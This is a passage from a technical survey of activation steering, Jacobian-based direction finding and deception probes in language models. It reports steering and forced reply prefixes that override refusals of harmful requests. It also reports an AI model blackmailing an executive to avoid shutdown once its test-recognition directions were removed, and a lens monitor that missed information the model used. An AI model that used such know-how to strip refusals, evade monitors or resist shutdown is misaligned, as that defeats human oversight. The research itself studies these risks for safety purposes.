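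The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and randomly initialized weights, and it does not cover the rounding in quantized models. More importantly, it concerns only exact matches. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. An activation would also become unreachable if a billionth of a random vector were added to it, though the model would behave the same. Exact unreachability therefore can't distinguish pernicious interventions from harmless ones.

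Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, deal with the same difficulty for measured properties of a model's output, by asking whether prompts can bring a property within a tolerance of a target. They divide the possible values into N bins and sample prompts at random. To find every bin that prompts hit with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples m must satisfy

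$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

If a formality score is divided into ten bins, and p and δ are both 5%, 104 prompts are enough. The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of properties, so the method would not work for a whole activation with thousands of coordinates. It could work for a few directions already known to affect the output.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one with the closest activation, then did the same at the next position. This recovered the original prompts from natural activations. For steered activations, no token matched even at the first position, and choosing the closest token each time usually produced the original, unsteered prompt. The search covered only prompts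 of the original length.

They then prefixed a harmful request with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant replies. In Llama-3.2-1B, this often overcame the model's refusal, as steering does, but the more examples they added, the further the activations moved from the steered ones.

### Reaching an output without reaching the state

Prompts can often produce a chosen output even if they cannot produce a chosen activation. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads the model to it almost surely within a limited number of steps. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues tested a simpler version with single tokens in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They searched for up to ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen next token the most likely one. For the token that actually came next,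 they succeeded over 97% of the time in three models from 2023. For tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of next tokens, they succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on the internal states that a prompt can produce in a single attention layer. When the layer receives only the fixed text, its output at a given token may have a part at right angles to the target output. If this part is longer than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the target. The limit kγ rises with the length of the prompt, and γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the prompt's vectors.

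Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that successful steering does not show that a model is vulnerable to prompts. But their theorem doesn't show that the model is safe from prompts either, because a different activation can lead to the same behavior. In one of their tests, forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its reply with "Here" raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% that steering achieved. In a version of the model trained to resist internal attacks, forcing the first word achieved nothing, while steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately.

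Steering can be made to resemble prompting more closely. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same reply with and without an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a small function that reads each token's activation h and decides how hard to push:

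$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned. This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favorably with prompting on two of them. Heyman and Vandeputte trained some versions to match the activations that the instruction produced, and others only to make the instructed replies likely. For attributes that a single direction describes poorly, training without matching the activations could improve steering.

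## How are the most influential directions found in large models?

Most of the methods so far start with a concept, find a direction for it, and then test whether the direction affects anything. Researchers can also start with the model's later layers, find the directions they respond to most strongly, and then ask what those directions represent. A direction found this way will have some effect, but ordinary inputs may never move the activation along it, and it may not match a concept.

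### The push with the largest response

Let J be the Jacobian from one layer to a later one on a given prompt. A small push v changes the later activation by about Jv, so the most effective push of length one is the v that maximizes

$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top J^\top J\,v$$

This v is called the leading right singular vector of J. Each later right singular vector is the most effective push at right angles to all the earlier ones. JᵀJ is the sensitivity matrix W_g for a single prompt, with the later layer as the output.

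Calculating all of J takes a lot of compute in a large model, but power iteration finds its leading vectors without the full matrix. It takes a random vector, multiplies it by JᵀJ, rescales it to length one and repeats. If JᵀJ multiplies one direction by 9 and another by 1, a vector that starts as (1, 1) becomes proportional to (9, 1), then (81, 1), then (729, 1).

Power steering, a method from 2026, uses these singular vectors to steer models. An older method, MELBO, uses nonlinear optimization to find a push of fixed length that changes the later layer as much as possible, so it can also use effects that a derivative misses. On Qwen3-14B, with questions about accepting correction or shutdown, the two methods shifted the answers about equally far, and both shifted them further than a contrastive vector (a difference between average activations). But at high strengths they often left the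 model without a clear answer, which never happened with the contrastive vector. They also had an advantage in this comparison, because each supplied 12 candidates, and selection among them was based on how they shifted labeled answers, so information about the concept entered at that stage.

A lower-ranked vector may be more useful than the one that produces the strongest response. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the second-ranked vector for one pair of layers raised accuracy on simple arithmetic from 6% to 90%. The top-ranked vector for the same layers was useless, and activations on ordinary arithmetic prompts extended only about a third as far along it as along a random direction.

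### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian from one prompt shows what a direction does on that prompt. To find directions with a consistent effect, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average over many prompts. For each layer ℓ, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

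where h is the residual stream. The average covers every token position t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. It therefore includes effects on later words as well as the next one.

Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix W_U gives one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "spider", for example, is the direction that raises the score of "spider" fastest, averaged over contexts and positions. Ranking the tokens by the dot product of their rows with an activation gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic call this readout the Jacobian lens.

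The logit lens applies the unembedding directly, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last layers but not earlier. On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments in the layers where the Jacobian lens listed "color". On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, removing the Jacobian-lens direction for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction.

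The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ask how much of an activation a few lens vectors can reproduce, using only positive weights. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such combinations can produce. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once. Together they explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions would explain.

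### Swapping and removing lens directions

To test what these directions do, the experimenters swapped an activation's coordinates along two lens vectors and left the component perpendicular to both unchanged. When Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

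They also made concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the rest. The table shows how often swaps succeeded. In the first task, the model had to name an item it had been told to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among its five most likely answers. In the second, a swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the one implied by the new intermediate concept.

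| What the experimenters swapped | Naming the item | Answering in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming task. The experimenters gave all pushes the same length in this task, although the rest of a concept vector is naturally almost four times as long as its J-space part. The comparison therefore shows the effect per unit of length, and the gap would probably be smaller at natural lengths. Some effect on naming is also expected, because the lens selects directions that make the model say particular words. The two-step results are stronger evidence because the model never says the intermediate word.

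Whether a lens direction affects a model's output also depends on the task. "Spanish" appeared among Sonnet 4.5's top lens words about equally often in four tasks involving a Spanish passage. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the model's answers in two of them. It said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. In the other two tasks, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

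Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions at each token position, varying the range of layers they edited. They kept the directions for words that the model was already likely to say next. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarization and recalling facts without answer options fell well below that of an unedited Haiku 4.5. Performance on judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage barely changed. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning. Since about 25 lens vectors are usually active, the model may still use some of the others for tasks that it can do after ten are removed.

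Removing the directions for selected words can also change how a model behaves in a safety test. In one scenario, an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, and the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. When the experimenters removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This suggests that recognizing the test was one reason the model behaved well, though it still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs. Removing the directions for an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the change came from general damage to the model.

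The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In their contribution, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but list several differences from the brain. One criticism also matters for counting directions. The figure of 25 active words may exaggerate how much the J-space holds, because several words can describe one object or scene. Later tests by Gurnee and colleagues support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

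In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication matters because outside researchers cannot edit Claude's activations.

### What averaging cancels

Dehaene and colleagues call averaging the central idea of the method, because it separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect limited to one context. But averaging can hide a direction that matters in every context.

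Suppose that moving an activation along v makes a model treat a statement as true. If the question is "Is this true?", the push raises the score of "yes" by 1. If the question is "Is this false?", it lowers the score by 1. When both questions are equally common, the average effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

The average squared effect is 1, but the lens vector for "yes" has no component along v. The lens could still find v through another word, such as "true", but only if v raises that word's score more consistently.

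In general, the average squared effect of a direction has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[J]\,v\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|(J-\mathbb{E}[J])\,v\|^2$$

The Jacobian lens uses only the average Jacobian, so it omits the second part, which measures how the effect varies between contexts. Even partial cancellation between contexts can hide most of a direction's effect. For example, if v raises a score by 1 in 60% of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other 40%, the average effect is 0.2. The square of that average is 0.04, while the average squared effect is 1, so the average Jacobian captures only 4% of the average squared effect.

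Averaging JᵀJ instead of J avoids the cancellation, because squaring removes the signs. The result is W_g, which can show that v is influential but not which word it promotes. Power steering has the same cancellation problem if it sums the Jacobians from several prompts before computing singular vectors. Stacking the Jacobians instead solves this, because left-multiplying the stacked matrix by its transpose gives the sum of the JᵀJ matrices.

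The lens can also miss directions that don't promote particular words. Its vectors are rows of W_U J_ℓ, a product that leaves out the derivative of the final normalization, so they would capture little of what entropy neurons do. Concepts without a one-token name are hard to find too. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection" appears in the lens as two separate words.

Their line-length experiment shows a model using information that the lens did not find. To continue a text with a fixed line width, Sonnet 4.5 has to keep track of how many characters it has written. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared among the top lens words. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break either. When the experimenters asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same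 swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A monitor that reads only the lens would have missed the count in the first task.

### Carried forward or recomputed?

If a feature is decodable at two layers, the later layer may have received it unchanged or computed it afresh. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, test this by fitting a linear map T, plus a constant b, from the residual stream at one layer to the stream k layers later, at the same token:

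$$\hat{h}_{\ell+k} = T h_\ell + b$$

They then measure how well the predicted activation matches the real one along the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature at the later layer. A good match suggests that the model carried the feature forward linearly, while a poor one suggests that a nonlinear step computed it or that attention brought it from another token.

For example, if u is −1 or 1 with equal probability, a later feature equal to 3u is perfectly predictable from u. If u is instead −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, a later feature equal to u² has no linear correlation with u, although u determines it completely. The test would correctly classify u² as recomputed.

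In the one model tested, many features at layer 10 could be predicted almost perfectly from one or four layers earlier, with R² above 0.95. Predictions were worse for features in later layers and generally worsened with distance. Layer 21 was an unexplained exception, where predictions were worst from ten layers earlier and improved at greater distances.

Szablewski and Masiak also estimate how many dimensions the linear part of the connection uses. They find matching pairs of directions in the two layers, with correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and compute

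$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

For layer 10, this gives 2,198 dimensions from one layer earlier, 1,453 from seven layers earlier and 1,291 from ten layers earlier. But the formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. A thousand pairs with a correlation of 0.1 and a thousand pairs with a correlation of 1 both give 1,000. The numbers therefore don't show how many directions the model carries forward intact.

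As a causal check, Szablewski and Masiak replaced the real activations with predicted ones at 5 of 256 token positions. When the activations were predicted from ten layers earlier, the model's text predictions worsened by 7.1% as much as when the same activations were set to zero. When they were predicted from fewer than five layers earlier, the figure was under 1.2%. The linear maps therefore preserve most of what the later layers use at these positions.

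This doesn't show that each direction in the map is causal. Suppose the earlier activation is (u, u) and the later feature is a copy of the second coordinate. A penalized regression gives each coordinate a weight of about ½ and predicts the feature almost perfectly. The map then predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will change the feature by about ½, but the feature doesn't change. A Jacobian would reveal the difference, because it measures how the feature responds to a change in each coordinate rather than how the two correlate.

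### How far the linear approximation holds

Methods based on Jacobians are most useful if one Jacobian works for many prompts and for pushes of useful size. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, build a steering method on this assumption. They model the deviation of an activation from a reference value as

$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$$

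where A_k is the Jacobian of layer k and u_k is the push after that layer. Control theory then gives a rule for pushing at every layer that balances the distance from a target against the size of the pushes:

$$u_k = (\beta_k - v_k\cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

Here v_k is a difference between average activations, such as those for harmless and toxic prompts, and β_k is the target position along it. The matrix K_k is computed from the later Jacobians to account for the predicted effect of each push. If the activation is already at the target, the push is zero. The method computes the Jacobians once, at an average activation, and reuses them for every prompt to save time.

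To justify this, Skifstad and colleagues compared the Jacobians of 50 inputs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the scores were about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, the middle layers scored about 0.5.

These scores are weaker evidence of linearity than they seem. The measure compares only the directions of a layer's strongest responses, not the pushes that cause them. A Jacobian J and its negative −J therefore get a perfect score of 1, even though every push has opposite effects under them and their average is zero. A high score doesn't rule out this kind of cancellation, which the Jacobian lens cannot detect.

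As for the range, the paper proves a bound on the distance from the target, assuming that each layer's linearization error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L_k\|\delta z_k\|^2$$

Doubling the deviation can therefore quadruple the error. Skifstad and colleagues estimated L_k from sampled runs, and the bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. The bound became looser for jailbreak attempts and for Japanese prompts steered toward code because the linearization errors grew. The steering remained stable in both cases. Skifstad and colleagues don't state a typical prediction error or a largest safe push, so the results don't establish a general range in which the approximation is accurate.

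In Llama-3-8B, the method still cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.12%, compared with 0.56% for the best earlier method, without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test. Part of this success comes from feedback, which corrects errors at each layer, so the linear model doesn't need to be as accurate. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians did slightly better when the targets were mild. At stronger targets, it usually made the text incoherent, while the Jacobian-based method mostly kept it readable, so the Jacobians appear to help most when the steering is strong.

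Moving a model's activations to the target value along a direction can still fail to produce the intended behavior. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 100% to zero, but it gave harmful help only 14% of the time. Steering at every token position instead of only the last raised the rate of harmful help to 77%.

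## Does a deception probe find something the model acts on?

A deception probe that scores well on new runs can distinguish a model's deceptive runs from its honest ones. This doesn't show that the model represents that it is deceiving, because the probe could be detecting differences in the runs' instructions, topics or wording. Even if the model does represent that it is deceiving, this representation may not help produce the deception. If it does, changing it would make the model deceive more or less.

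An experiment in *The Secret Agenda* (2025) shows that good separation can leave the stronger claims open. The researchers gave Llama models 149 versions of a scenario that tempts an AI stock trader to use inside information. Sparse autoencoder features separated runs in which the model made the trade from runs in which it refused. But the features that separated them best had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", and a reply that places a trade will contain quantities and orders whether or not it deceives anyone.

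### What else differs between lies and honest answers?

One way to rule out such differences is to use identical text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of runs with the same unfinished statement of fact. The system prompt called the assistant honest in one run and deceptive in the other. The probes received activations only from the statement's tokens, not from the word "deceptive" itself. Attention can still carry information about that word to later tokens, so the probes may detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

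Another approach is to compare lies with mistakes. Nyoma (*Rift*, 2026) trained one GPT-2 model to answer incorrectly when the question contained a trigger and correctly otherwise. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how widely each run's activations spread, using the share of their singular values outside the largest eight. In GPT-2 small, this share was 0.165 for the triggered lies and 0.077 for the naive liar's identical answers. Nyoma concludes that the measure detects a conflict with known facts.

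The trigger may explain the gap instead. By Nyoma's description, only the prompts for the triggered lies contain it, and the measure rises with the number of tokens. Without the trigger, the first model scored 0.076 when answering correctly, almost the same as the naive liar's score when answering wrongly. Giving the naive liar prompts with the trigger would show whether the trigger explains the gap. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded honest prompts to the length of the prompts for lies, and the lies still scored higher on all 20 facts. But the padding repeated one short phrase, so it matched the roleplay instruction's length but not its variety.

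### A truth probe in a model told to lie

*Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, tests whether a model uses the features that a probe reads. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly, answering only "True" or "False". Even under this instruction, their probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

To analyze the probe, they ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how sensitive the output (the score for "True" minus the score for "False") was to each one. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 7 of their top 50, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of 11–14% is small but far above chance, since two random sets of 200 features would share about 2.

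Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activation. Removing features that appeared in both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, and removing random features still flipped 1%.

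The table compares groups of 16 features. The procedure that selected the first group looks for a few features whose actual contributions add up to the probe's reading, so it accounts for how strongly each feature is active.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| In both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
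| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found a direction that affects the output. The features that contributed most to the probe's reading had nearly as much effect. The weak result for the best-aligned features is a reason not to judge features by the angle of their directions alone, but it is not evidence that what the probe reads has no effect on the output.

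Removing 16 shared features made the model follow an instruction to deceive slightly more often. In a test on 800 statements, the prompt asked for wrong answers, and the removal lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. It flipped 90 answers, of which about 74 went from correct to wrong and only 16 from wrong to correct. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Much of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. If both answers had been equally easy to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have gone from "True" to "False".

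This makes sense if the features carry evidence that a statement is true. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let i be 1 for an instruction to answer honestly and −1 for an instruction to lie. A model that follows its instructions gives the answer

$$a = t \cdot i$$

where 1 means "True" and −1 means "False". To compute this, it needs the truth of the statement and the instruction, but it does not need any variable for whether it is deceiving someone. Reversing t reverses honest answers and lies alike. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model uses information about truth. It says little about information that the model is deceiving, because the deception comes from the instruction. Tiwari and colleagues themselves state that their methods do not establish that the features implement deception as a general mechanism.

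### A direction that did not switch lying on or off

Nyoma tried to control lying in Qwen2.5-1.5B by steering its activations. The steering vector was the average activation when the model lied in a roleplay minus the average when it answered honestly. Adding the vector to honest runs produced a plausible false answer in 0 of 8 cases, and subtracting it from lying runs restored the true answer in 0 of 8. Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected from their activations but not controlled by changing them.

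Nyoma cites an average AUROC of 0.93 as evidence of readability, but that figure comes from probes trained on one model family and tested on another, not from the vector in the steering test. To make the families comparable, Nyoma gave the probes each activation's similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The probes' success depended partly on prompt length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the deceptive ones in length, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near zero, although transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90.

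The model may still use information about deception, even though the pushes failed. The vector includes everything that distinguishes a fiction game from a plain question, and strong pushes produced fiction-like fragments, such as "Snowfall" as an answer about Everest. A second vector, from lies told in a bluffing game, worked no better. But telling a lie requires choosing a particular false answer, which a general push toward deception might not supply. Subtracting the vector leaves the instruction to lie in the prompt, where later layers can still access it. After eight failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

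If one direction fails to change a model's behavior, others may succeed. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions to change yes-or-no judgments of simple facts. With five directions, random mixtures switched 100% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Gemma-2-9B. Because the training rewarded changing the answers, some of these directions may work through mechanisms that the models do not normally use. Still, the results show that several independent directions can control one kind of answer in a model.

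A feature can also have the wrong label. In another experiment in *The Secret Agenda*, models played a game in which lying about their faction helped them win. Turning features labeled as deception up or down in a Llama model did not stop the lies. But these features were seldom active while the model lied, and their labels were machine-generated, so they may not have represented deception.

Nyoma also reports that pushing GPT-2 small's activations from deceptive toward honest modestly increased correct answers to triggered questions, from an average of 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20 over three training runs.

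### Evidence that truth directions can steer

For truth, the evidence of control is stronger. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed LLaMA-2 models two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They took a direction from statements about cities and added it to activations at the end of a statement about Spanish vocabulary. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect of the push on false statements is

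$$\frac{D_{\text{pushed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between average activations scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 in the reverse test on true ones. A logistic regression probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as accurately. One would expect this gap if the probe's weights form a filter rather than a pattern.

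The push may instead have changed something close to truth, such as how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, even though it classified truth worse than chance on some other datasets. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so this test cannot cleanly separate them.

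Later studies confirm that such control is possible but find that it varies. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) shifted activations in four models along the differences between average activations for true and false answers. In most tests of the Llama, Mistral and SmolLM models, every answer switched. In Qwen3-4B, between 11% and 100% switched, depending on the dataset. These results are for the layer and strength that worked best in each case.

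In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a truth direction that works across many domains with truth directions specific to a single domain. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured its preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction also contains information about sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy direction lowered the odds even more.

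There is also a reason to expect language models to use the truth of earlier statements when predicting text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps predict what follows. Consistent with this, a pretrained model gave the correct ending of a sentence a lower probability after two false sentences than after true ones.

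### Deception without an instruction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that a model is instructed to tell with lies that it is only given an incentive to tell. In one scenario, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure injured a worker. The prompt includes a warning that reporting the failure will bring heavy fines, followed by a question about whether the failure caused an injury. In the instructed version of such tasks, the system prompt includes an instruction to fabricate or omit facts.

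The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. This is clear evidence that the two directions share a component. But only 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other for fabrication, and 19% for omission (the squared cosines).

Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% balanced accuracy on instructed deception. When probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, the best result was 89%. Probes trained to also distinguish fabrication from omission did much worse. One such probe, trained on instructed examples, identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

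Unlike Nyoma, Luikham managed to steer deception both up and down. The table shows how deceptive the replies to tempting prompts were, from 0 to 100. Another language model scored the replies, and its verdicts matched a person's in 82–85% of checks.

| Direction | Fabrication, subtracted | Fabrication, added | Omission, subtracted | Omission, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
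| From instructed deception | 1 | 85 | 17 | 76 |
| From spontaneous deception | 4 | 46 | 14 | 88 |
| Random (range of six) | 4–11 | 4–7 | 45–60 | 37–52 |

The replies stayed coherent at this strength. Pushes in random directions had little effect on average, so general damage to the model cannot explain the change. This is the best evidence here that a direction derived from deceptive runs can control uninstructed deception, although it covers only one model.

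The steering result is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Luikham steered at every token and at 14 successive layers, and the effects add up. The most effective vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception reached only 53% accuracy, close to guessing. Steering with these vectors may act like adding an instruction to lie or be honest. Copying activation differences of natural size between closely matched runs would better test what happens without steering.

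Bajwa and Poesio also found that the method that best detects a behavior is often not the one that best steers it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression was best for detecting deception and differences between averages were best for steering it, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection.

### What an instruction to lie leaves untested

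*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as misrepresenting information that a system has, with the intent to mislead the recipient and achieve an objective, which may come from the system or from outside. Imagine a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce an insider trade and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade or hide it. A quarter of the time, it will announce a trade and a plan to hide it. This output looks deceptive, but the program produced it by chance, without any intent to mislead.

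Language models also choose words partly at random. Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B about records in their prompts and measured which answer each model favored before sampling. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one reply in five was false, including some where the model had favored the true answer. Labeling a probe's training data by the final text would mark those replies as deceptive.

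A model's later report of what it chose, or why, can also mislead, because it does not establish that the choice existed earlier. When Shkolnikov told the models to secretly choose one of ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt named the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

A model may prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading someone. To test this, Shkolnikov varied whether a manager already knew that a trade relied on inside information. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealing the source was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended strongly on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

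An experiment that tells a model to lie or supplies a deceptive tactic also can't show whether the model would come up with the deception from an incentive alone. When a prompt gave a reason to conceal the source, also supplying a tactic raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Even without a supplied tactic, the model may be reproducing a strategy from its training data.

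Tiwari and colleagues ask the model for false answers in the prompt, and nobody needs to be misled. Luikham uses tempting scenarios without that request, but does not vary what the recipient knows. Shkolnikov varies this in the prompt but does not edit activations, so the result does not show which internal directions carry the effect. Researchers could get evidence closer to deception in the stricter sense by both varying the recipient's knowledge and editing activations. They could hold the incentive fixed, change only what the recipient knows, and test whether copying the resulting difference in activations changes the model's preference for concealment.

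### Probes as alarms

A probe can help detect deception even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. Suppose a pressure in the prompt makes a model deceive and also shifts its activations along a direction that no later layer uses. Editing that direction will not prevent the deception, but a probe reading it will detect the deception for as long as the same pressure causes both the deception and the shift. Ying and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that general truth directions may be good enough for monitoring, though not for steering.

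A direction can affect the output and still be a poor detector. In LLaMA-2, steering along the direction for likely text changed the model's judgments of truth, but the direction didn't reliably distinguish true statements from false ones. A detector's value depends on how often its flags are correct on the inputs it will encounter. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, only about 9% of the replies it flags will be deceptive.

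The correlation can also fail to hold when the kind of deception changes. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes for one type of truth, such as empirical or logical, worked well on the others. But the probes barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. Some of these changes may not be lies, because an expert's opinion can be a reason to change one's mind.

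The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that detects whether statements are literally true should fail this test, so the result depends partly on the definition of lying.

They could predict most failures by comparing the probes' weights. For two probes w_A and w_B, and test activations with covariance Σ, they computed

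$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data predicted how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) better than the ordinary cosine did (R² = 0.56). The ordinary cosine gives full weight to directions along which the activations barely vary.

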